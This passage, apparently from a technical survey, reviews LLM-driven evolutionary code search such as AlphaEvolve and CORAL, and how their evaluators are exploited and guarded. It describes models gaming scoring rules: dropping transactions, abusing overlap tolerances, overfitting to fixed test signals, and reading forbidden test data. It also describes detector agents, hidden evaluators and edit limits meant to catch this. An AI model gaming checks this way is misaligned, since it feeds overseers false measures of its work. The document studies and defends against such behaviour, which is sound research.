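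Even so, the practical gain is small. For n × n matrices, the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.792 with the new method and n^2.807 with Strassen's. The count of 48 also excludes additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, which take time. Maple itself generally uses the ordinary method, according to johnpmay.

### Success rates across mathematics

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems where the goal is to construct a mathematical object that scores well. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the known constructions are probably already optimal, so a match may be the best possible result.

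Davis counted 13 improvements, of which seven were in elementary geometry, five in real analysis and one in combinatorics. He objected that Google had named only the problems with improvements, and had not said how much human effort or computing each took. The later study of 67 problems by Georgiev and colleagues largely answered the first objection by covering every problem the researchers tried, including some they attempted only briefly.

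Its abstract says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Exact totals would depend on how one counts, because many of the problems have a separate record for each size or dimension. The individual results are more informative:

| Quantity | Best bound before | AlphaEvolve's bound | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 3% |
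| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 65% |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.1% |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 8% |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 0.4% |

The true value of each quantity lies between a proven lower bound and a proven upper bound. The last column, calculated from the bounds in the study, shows how much of the earlier gap between them the new result closed. For the kissing number, the upper bound is 868, so the gap was 276 and AlphaEvolve closed 1/276 of it. A small share isn't necessarily a poor result, because if the true minimum overlap is very close to 0.3809, almost no improvement was possible.

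### Records that other methods challenged

AlphaEvolve's first record on the second autocorrelation inequality, 0.8962, came from a quick experiment. Boyer and Li independently beat it with gradient-based optimisation, reaching 0.9016. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and after a few hours it also arrived at gradient-based methods. With some extra heuristics, it eventually reached 0.961, using a function with 50,000 steps.

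Damek Davis tried a range of optimisation methods and couldn't improve on the record for the first autocorrelation inequality. However, the earlier bound seems to have been easy to beat, since AlphaEvolve could do it with a small model for a few dollars.

Outsiders have also matched many of AlphaEvolve's results with other systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source evolutionary agent equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. As described earlier, simple sampling methods matched several more, and general-purpose solvers improved on its packing of 32 circles. AlphaEvolve's records are real, but matching them in these cases required neither its particular search method nor Google's models.

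A single record also gives little information about other sizes of the same problem. The previous kissing-number record in 11 dimensions, 592, came from Ganzhinov's study of symmetric arrangements, which also improved the bounds in 10 and 14 dimensions. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres is valid but applies only in 11 dimensions. Davis found the symmetry approach more interesting mathematically and more likely to lead to further results, though he stressed that he isn't a mathematician.

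The Kakeya needle problem shows the same difference within one study. The program must overlap n thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. When AlphaEvolve could search separately for each n, it beat a standard construction by Keich within five to ten steps. Georgiev and colleagues then asked for a short, readable program that works for any n. The triangles placed by the first programs covered more area than Keich's construction when n was large. AlphaEvolve made progress only after the researchers suggested Keich's construction as a starting point.

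### How much came from the experts

Georgiev and colleagues report that advice from a subject expert always led to much better results than advice from someone without that expertise.

The clearest example involves Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite grid is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid has a line through it that lies in the set, except perhaps at that point. The aim is to find a small one. For a q × q grid, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians knew of sets with about q² − q^1.5 points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q of the q² points. The researchers then told it that leaving out q^1.5 points was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^1.5 points and eventually matched the known size.

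This hint isn't available for an unsolved problem, because nobody knows what is possible. But AlphaEvolve could find the construction once it had a target, so the first failure wasn't due to a lack of mathematical knowledge in the model.

AlphaEvolve needed more specific help to set the record for difference bases. A difference base is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the goal is to minimise the square of the set's size divided by n. AlphaEvolve did not beat the existing bound until the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known construction. For the first autocorrelation inequality, they told it about an existing optimisation method, which it then developed further.

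Researchers sometimes improved AlphaEvolve's result. In three dimensions, it proposed a promising but complicated Nikodym set. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction, which beat the previous best.

The researchers needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, so a small team can try dozens. This is a strong practical argument for the method, but the average may not hold for harder projects, such as those that took the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* many months.

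### Google's production figures

A program in production faces real workloads, so a gain there can't come from a flaw in a simulator. These are the main figures that Google DeepMind gave in May 2025 and that Google DeepMind added in May 2026:

| System | What changed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Borg, which schedules work in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average | 2025 |
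| A matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster, with training time down 1% | 2025 |
| FlashAttention, a kernel used in language models | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Spanner, Google's distributed database | 20% less write amplification, the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request | 2026 |
| Compiled software | Nearly 9% less storage | 2026 |

The scheduling result has the best support, because the evolved rule had already been in production for more than a year when Google announced it. The rule is short and readable, so engineers can see how it works and fix it if something goes wrong.

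The Gemini figures show why a faster kernel is not the same as a faster system. If the kernel originally took a share f of the training time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the time saved is

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 f.

If a 23% kernel speedup cut total training time by 1%, the kernel took about 5% of that time. A 1% saving is still considerable on a large training run, but someone who saw only the 23% figure might expect far more. The FlashAttention figure is a maximum for one kernel.

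AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The new version had to pass checks that its results were still correct. In 2025 Google said the change would go into an upcoming chip. In 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit from AlphaEvolve was in the silicon of Google's next-generation TPUs. The two statements may refer to the same circuit. Use in a chip is good evidence that Google's engineers trusted the design, but Google gives no figures for improvements in speed, area or energy use.

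Several of the other results from 2026 come from research or from Google's customers. On a task that involves planning power flow through an electricity grid, a neural network went from finding workable solutions in 14% of cases to finding them in over 88%. There is no mention in the post of any grid operator using it. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% over already heavily optimised solutions, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

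All of these figures come from Google or its partners, who have a commercial interest in the system. Davis called the 2025 results impressive but said Google had published too little for him to judge them in depth. The public figures don't include failed searches. Large savings on Google's systems would pay for many failures, so the company could reasonably use AlphaEvolve even if it rarely succeeds. The figures also don't show what the same engineers could have achieved with an ordinary tuner or by asking a model for separate programs.

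### Systems research and the cache policy

Most of the results by Cheng and colleagues are less well confirmed than the Borg rule, because they come from simulators. The transaction-scheduling result and the 6% saving on interruptible cloud machines are useful comparisons with human designs, but neither measures a saving on a live system.

The cache-eviction policy from Poudel and colleagues has been through a stricter test. Unlike the exploits that their first evaluator accepted, the policy that they recommend discards the required share of the cache. It gives each token t the score

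s(t) = 0.55 × local(t) + 0.30 × density(t) + 0.15 × maxhead(t).

The first term measures how much attention the token receives from the most recent part of the prompt, the second how much attention it and its neighbours receive, and the third how strongly any one group of attention heads focuses on it. The policy then keeps the blocks of 20 tokens with the highest average scores.

The researchers tested it on two language models and two prompt lengths with the same weights each time. With 88% of the cache discarded, it beat the best existing method they tried in all four cases:

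| Model and prompt length | Evolved policy | Best existing method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 4,096 tokens | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8,192 tokens | 89.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4,096 tokens | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,192 tokens | 88.6 | 74.7 |

This is good evidence that the policy works beyond one model, although it comes from the team that developed the policy. The policy's advantage disappears when it discards half the cache or less, and it does worse than existing methods at understanding long documents. The comparison left out methods that read the prompt twice.

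Evolution contributed little of the final gain. In the early rounds, OpenEvolve used five measurements of each token and stalled at a score of 83.6, even though its policies discarded only 12% of the cache. A later version scored about 40 points below existing methods when it had to discard 83% of the cache. The researchers then reviewed 17 possible measurements and started a new search from a program built around three of them.

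That starting program already scored about 91.2 with 83% of the cache discarded. Evolution changed its weights from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to the ones above, and the score rose to 91.4. The failed rounds helped the researchers see that the measurements were the problem. But the policy's success mainly supports their choice of new measurements, and the last search was close to ordinary tuning. This fits Cheng and colleagues' prediction that human researchers will increasingly focus on formulating problems and setting direction.

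### Search and direct proof in late 2026

By late 2026, models that write proofs directly had overtaken evolutionary search on matrix multiplication, one of its best-known problems. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of multiplying large matrices by an exponent ω, the smallest number for which some method can multiply n × n matrices in roughly n^ω operations. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method did not lower the best known exponent, because other methods had already reached about 2.37, though they are far too slow for matrices of any practical size.

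AlphaEvolve did help with those methods a year later. In the approach that had produced the previous record, a computer chooses a long list of numbers that satisfy certain constraints, and any valid list proves an upper bound on ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) wrote a gradient-based optimiser that could handle about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000, then used AlphaEvolve to improve it.

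| Result | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|
| Previous record (2025) | 2.371339 |
| Gradient-based optimiser alone (August 2026) | about 2.371242 |
| Optimiser after changes by AlphaEvolve (August 2026) | 2.371177 |
| Quasi-Newton optimiser (October 2026) | 2.371159 |
| OpenAI's proof (October 2026) | 2.25 |

AlphaEvolve supplied about 40% of the August gain. The reported results from before and after its use give an unusually clear measure of its contribution, although further work by hand might have produced a similar improvement.

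Zadeh (2026) broke the record less than two months later, in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*. Zadeh kept the formulation from Dupont and colleagues but reduced the search to 212,820 numbers, rescaled them to suit the problem, and optimised them with L-BFGS-B, a standard method in SciPy. A separate program then checked the bound exactly. This is further evidence that progress within this framework didn't require evolution.

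OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4 lowered the August bound by about 0.12, some 750 times the improvement that Dupont and colleagues had made. The proof uses a different kind of argument, which begins with a way to combine many polynomial multiplications into fewer, rather than choosing better numbers for the old approach. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned the result into an explicit algorithm, but the algorithm would be useful only for unimaginably large matrices.

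The matrix bound is part of a collection of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of these groups and records a version of the main result in Lean for 19, including the matrix bound. Lean is a language for computer-checked proofs. A proof checked in Lean is as easy to confirm as a sphere arrangement, and it can establish a claim about infinitely many cases.

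Evolutionary search usually can't do that by itself. One of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried was Crouzeix's conjecture, which says that

‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 × max |p(z)|

for every square matrix A and every polynomial p, where z ranges over a region of the complex plane that depends on A. A search can look for a matrix and polynomial that break the inequality, but finding none doesn't prove that it always holds. OpenAI's collection contains a proof of the full conjecture.

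The two methods can also work together. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a general way to construct Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side. The construction works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof of the set's size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked it by hand.

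Evolutionary search remains a natural choice when the goal is a program, such as a scheduling rule or a faster kernel, since there may be no theorem to prove. But in its guide, Google Cloud advises against using AlphaEvolve for linear programming and other convex problems, where existing algorithms give exact answers and will probably do better. It recommends AlphaEvolve mainly for improving code and for problems that users can't reduce to a fixed list of variables.

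## What makes a score follow its purpose more closely?

Programs for real systems can rarely be checked as exactly as a sphere arrangement. Researchers have tried to make the score better reflect the intended objective by checking more requirements, limiting which code the model can change, having a second model read each candidate, hiding the evaluator, and revising the evaluator during the search.

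Complete checks have the best support, because they stop a known exploit whatever the model does. The other remedies have less evidence behind them, and each can make the search lose good programs or useful information.

### Complete validity checks

Once the transaction-scheduling evaluator confirms that every transaction appears exactly once, no program can gain by leaving some out. The hard part is thinking of every requirement. *CORAL* (2026), a paper on coding agents that direct their own search, lists further errors that its developers found in the shared evaluators for systems tasks:

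- The PRISM evaluator skipped any test case on which the program crashed or ran out of time.
- The transaction-scheduling evaluator gave ordinary scores to schedules that broke the required order of conflicting operations.
- The evaluator for spreading experts over processors skipped experts that had no copies, instead of penalising the imbalance.

The transaction-scheduling evaluator therefore had at least two separate gaps, which different groups found.

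A check can also be too loose. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a circle-packing evaluator that at first didn't check whether circles crossed the boundary or overlapped. The first repair added both tests but allowed overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸, which later programs exploited. This allowance can add at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to the sum of the 26 radii, but the best published packings differ only in the eighth decimal place, so it could decide who holds the record.

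Researchers disagree about what to do with a program that fails a check. Poudel and colleagues treat it as invalid, however well it scores. Their evaluator for token-by-token cache policies requires exactly the budgeted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. Cheng and colleagues prefer to reduce the program's score, because a failed program may contain a good idea. In one of their runs, a program timed out after 600 seconds, but became the best in the run after the model repaired it.

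Reducing the scores of invalid programs is safe only if none of them can still outrank a valid one. Subtracting 1,000 points from the schedule with only 3 of 300 transactions would leave it with 20,277, still far ahead of every complete schedule.

### Testing the winner again

Re-running the winner corrects for a lucky score only if scores vary between runs. Repeating the same calculation adds nothing. CORAL's developers removed a step that did this by averaging three identical evaluations.

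New workloads provide a harder test. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to search for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written program it replaced. Because both programs run on the same workload, they can be compared directly without knowing the best possible answer.

One search for weaknesses covered 30 evolved programs from OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram, another evolutionary framework, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 in correctness and 6 in the quality of the answer. One evolved program assigned copies of experts in batches of 20, choosing from a list of the busiest experts. With only 8 experts and 288 copies to assign, it ran past the end of the list and crashed. The original program assigned one copy at a time and didn't have this problem.

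Zhou and colleagues then put this test inside AdaEvolve's loop, using Opus 4.6. They ran 100 rounds of the weakness search on every candidate, penalized any weakness found, and gave the model an explanation. For comparison, they also tried only warning the model in the prompt about the four kinds of weakness. Higher numbers in the table are better, except for Cloudcast. The LLM-SQL task is to reorder database tables so that successive prompts share more text.

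| Task | Human program | AdaEvolve | AdaEvolve with warning | AdaEvolve with weakness search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (cost) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |
| Expert load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| PRISM | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| LLM-SQL | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |

With only the warning, the final program still had at least one weakness on every task. When the weakness search was added to the loop, it found no weaknesses in the final programs. The gain on transaction scheduling fell from about 50% to 4% and the gain on PRISM disappeared, but the gain on expert load balancing rose from 12% to 21%.

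The lost gains may have been real. The rule penalises a program that does worse than the original on any workload, even if its only fault there is running too slowly or using too much memory. That is sensible for a scheduler that must respond in milliseconds, but too strict for a job that runs overnight. The final programs passed the same kind of test that had guided the search, so a different test might still find weaknesses.

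### Limits on which code may change

Restricting edits can keep the model from changing the evaluator's constraints, so Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with diff edits. They suggest allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, and first removing from the file any code the search doesn't need.

This protection can also block useful changes. In the EvoTrace comparison, diffs led to far more retuning of numbers than full programs did, so a search restricted to diffs may be less likely to find a new algorithm. Nobody has measured how many exploits a restriction prevents for each useful change it blocks.

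Limits on what a model can change also have to be enforced. OpenEvolve let a model change a function that comments had marked as off limits. Ai and colleagues enforced their limits more strictly when they evolved the OR-Tools solver. Their system accepted a candidate patch only if it changed nothing outside four permitted files. The evaluator then applied the patch to a fresh copy of the solver. Even if the agent had changed the test problems, build process or scoring code in its own workspace, the evaluator used the original versions.

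Edit limits don't prevent exploits in the code an agent is allowed to change. Because a scheduler produces the schedule, for example, it can still return just three of 300 transactions, and only a check on its output can prevent that.

### A second agent that looks for exploits

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada tested a different safeguard in their system Vesper (*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, 2026). After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. A candidate that the agent flags as exploiting the evaluator can't become a parent, so its code doesn't spread through the archive.

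The experiments were on circle packing, with gpt-5.1-codex-mini as the second agent in every case. Each condition had two runs and a budget of 40 million tokens. In half of the conditions, the agents writing the programs could also look up earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Could look up earlier attempts | Programs per run, detector off and on | Share flagged | Best valid score, detector off and on |
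|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452, 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599, 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 742, 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599, 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110, 101 | 0% | 2.63586, 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 90, 87 | 0% | 2.63598, 2.61232 |

Without the detector, gpt-5.2-codex produced programs with scores above 10¹⁰. These were certainly exploits, because the circles have to fit inside a square of area 1, so the sum of their radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The weaker model's highest score without the detector was an ordinary 2.636. This supports the paper's conclusion that the stronger model exploited the evaluator more often, although the comparison covers only two models.

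The paper also states that the detector improved results for gpt-5.2-codex, but the best valid scores were equal in one condition and lower with the detector in the other. For the runs without a detector, the researchers excluded every score above 3 before choosing the best valid program. That simple rule was enough to recover an excellent packing, so the exploits hadn't ruined those searches.

The detector also uses tokens to read each candidate, and runs with gpt-5.2-codex produced about a quarter fewer programs when it was on. With the smaller model, the detector flagged nothing and reduced the number of programs by at most 8%, so the lower scores there were probably largely due to chance.

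Ishibashi and colleagues give no measure of the detector's accuracy, so we don't know how many programs it wrongly flagged or how many exploits it missed. Measuring accuracy requires programs that people have already labelled. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) compares detectors with human labels, using a score that falls with both misses and false alarms.

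Reducing one of the two errors usually increases the other. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating during code generation, tightening one detector's threshold from 1% to 0.1% cut its flag rate from 2.3% to 0.2%, but also cut the share of cheating it caught from 84% to 67%.

Misses are especially costly in an evolutionary search. Suppose a run of 400 candidates contains 20 exploits, and a detector catches 84% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest programs. It would miss about 3 exploits and discard about 8 honest programs. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is

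1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%.

If the detector misses even one program that exploits the score, that program can take over much of the later search. The detector also checks programs derived from it, but may well miss the same trick again. Wrongly discarding a legitimate program usually does less harm, since the model can often write a similar one later. The exception is a program with a rare good idea, which may look suspicious because it is unusual.

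A detector is probably most useful after ordinary checks have removed the obvious exploits. For *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately read 453 GPU kernels that had passed a hidden correctness test and beaten a corrected speed baseline. The audit confirmed six remaining exploits (1.3%), a rate low enough for a person to inspect every flagged program.

### Hiding the evaluator

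An agent that can read the evaluator learns what the task requires, but it may also learn the exact test cases. Ai and colleagues measured both effects. Their system, EvoTrias, gives the agent the objective, the constraints and an explanation of what each metric means. It tells the agent not to read the evaluator's code, blocks attempts to do so and, where possible, runs the evaluator as a separate service. After each attempt at the task, the agent receives only the score, the summary metrics and whether the program was valid.

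The experiment used the signal-processing task, in which a program must filter noise out of a changing signal. The evaluator scores the program on five fixed signals for qualities such as smoothness and accuracy. The researchers tested EvoTrias and two versions of CORAL, one with a single agent and one with four, all using GLM-5.2. They ran each system three times with the evaluator's code exposed and three times with it hidden. In the exposed runs, the instructions pointed the agents to the code.

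They then scored each run's final program on two sets of new signals. One had 25 signals of the same five types. The other had 20 signals from a wider range, with five extra types, other kinds of noise and different filter settings.

| System | Evaluator's code | Original 5 signals | 25 new signals of the same types | 20 signals from a wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
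| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Exposure raised the original score by 0.093 on average. The gain fell to 0.052 on new signals of the same types and to 0.009 on the wider range of signals. Most of the apparent gain therefore depended on the kinds of signal in the evaluator.

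On the wider range, exposing the evaluator lowered the scores of EvoTrias and four-agent CORAL by 0.020 each but raised the score of one-agent CORAL by 0.066. Hiding the evaluator may therefore have withheld information that the single agent could have used. Even with the evaluator exposed, one-agent CORAL scored 0.705, which was below the other two systems' scores with the evaluator hidden.

One of the exposed CORAL programs overfit by guessing which of the five signal types it had received and applying settings that, according to its own comments, the agent had tuned to the evaluator's fixed cases. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the wider range. A program that EvoTrias wrote without seeing the evaluator estimated the noise from each signal and scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on the wider range.

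The CORAL program also had a trick that new signals can't expose. The evaluator penalises a filter if its last output lags behind the input, so the program copied the last noisy value straight to the output:

```python
out[-1] = x[-1]   # no lag, but no filtering either
```

All three sets of signals use the same scoring rule, so this line helps on all of them. Some of the 0.066 that one-agent CORAL kept may therefore come from a flaw in the scoring rule rather than from better filtering.

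The smaller differences could also be chance. In a separate experiment, three runs of EvoTrias with a hidden evaluator averaged 0.760 on the original signals, compared with 0.733 here, a larger difference than either loss of 0.020. The researchers were testing a central feature of their own system, and they had to add the blocking to CORAL themselves. An independent replication with more runs would be valuable.

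Ai and colleagues found that showing the agent both the scoring rule and the test cases changed circle-packing scores by less than 1%, which makes sense because the task has only one case. For tasks with many cases, a reasonable compromise would be to show the scoring rule and hide the test cases, but they didn't test showing the rule alone.

*Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models improve the software around other agents, lets the model read validation scores and even expected answers, but doesn't let it read the final test data or change the scoring code. An audit found that some trials broke these rules, so the researchers gave those trials zero and published the corrected average.

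### Evaluators that change during the search

The evaluator itself may need improvement, either because it contains errors or because a proper test would take too many resources to run on every candidate. A language model can revise the evaluator during the search, but each revision then needs a correctness check from outside the search loop.

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of slow tests. For example, testing a fast-charging method on a physical battery cell takes about four days. Janus has a language model write programs, called proxies, that quickly predict the test's result. It fits the proxies to the real results so far and keeps those that best identify the top candidates.

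A fixed proxy can fail badly. In one experiment, researchers trained a proxy on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, then used it to guide a wider search. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The search had moved to proteins unlike those in the training data and selected ones that the proxy scored too highly.

Janus therefore uses proxies only to decide which candidates to test properly. It gives each waiting candidate the priority

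w₁ps + w₂pu + w₃n,

where p is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, s its predicted score, u the uncertainty of that score and n how different its code is from earlier programs. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between them. Only a candidate that passes the real test can become a parent. Janus also regularly sends candidates to the real test without ranking them, in case all the proxies share the same blind spot.

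On five simulated engineering tasks, with three runs each, Janus reached 99% of the final gain of the same kind of search without proxies, with 59.1% fewer real tests on average. The reduction ranged from 8 of 48 tests on an optical design to 24 of 29 on an inventory problem. When the proxies stopped evolving, the final gain fell by 13% on a network task and by 34% on the optical one.

The whole system depends on the real test, which here is a detailed simulation. If that simulation has a flaw, better proxies will help the search find it sooner.

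*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* addresses errors in the evaluator. The search uses a local evaluator for most scores and consults a more trusted one only between phases. When the two disagree about a program, the system saves the case. It accepts a change to the local evaluator only if the change resolves more of the saved disagreements without breaking cases that already worked. The system found the loose overlap allowance in circle packing this way. But evaluators that agree on past cases may still disagree on the next program, and an exploit that both evaluators accept will never appear as a disagreement.

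*MEMENTO* (2026) relies on a weaker anchor. It evolves evaluators for control programs and chooses between them by a majority vote of several language-model judgments, which draw on how each evaluator scores the initial control program's behaviour. It then keeps the winning evaluator unchanged while evolving better control programs. If the judgments share a mistake, voting won't correct it. Later programs may also behave very differently from the initial one, which is how the fixed protein proxy failed.

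### What a paper should report

Each possible source of a gain needs different evidence:

| Possible source of a gain | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| New program structure | The full code of the starting program, the winner and its lineage |
| Tuned constants | The tuning ceiling of an earlier program, which constants the tuner could change, and the result of tuning the winner in the same way |
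| An idea the model already knew | The exact model, prompt and hints, and the best of many independent samples |
| More computation | Tokens, proposals, evaluations and running time for every method |
| Luck | The result of every independent run, and new scores for the winner |
| Overfitting | A held-out test that played no part in choosing the winner |
| An evaluator exploit | The evaluator's code, every correction to it, and results before and after removing exploits |

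Oved and colleagues recommend comparing frameworks by reporting the expected best score for every combination of runs and iterations. Anyone with complete logs can calculate this without rerunning the search. They also resampled their 40 runs 2,000 times to estimate how often a smaller budget would rank the frameworks differently from the full budget. On every task, the ranking became reliable only after a large part of the budget had been used.

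Their full protocol needs 8,000 proposals for each framework and task, which is more than many groups can run. A group with three runs can still report all three and avoid treating a small difference as evidence that one framework is better.

Papers should report corrected scores next to the original ones. The main results table in *Evolution or Illusion?* still ranks AdaEvolve first on transaction scheduling because of its exploit. The researchers explain this in the text, but someone who copied the score from the table would miss the explanation. Papers should also state the evaluator's version, since scores from CORAL's corrected evaluator may not be comparable with older scores.

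The most useful thing to publish is the evaluator together with the complete record of a search: every candidate, its parent, its prompt and its score. Other researchers can then trace lineages, count tokens, re-run winners and apply checks that nobody had thought of during the search. Such a record let Oved and colleagues remove the exploits from their later comparison without repeating the searches.
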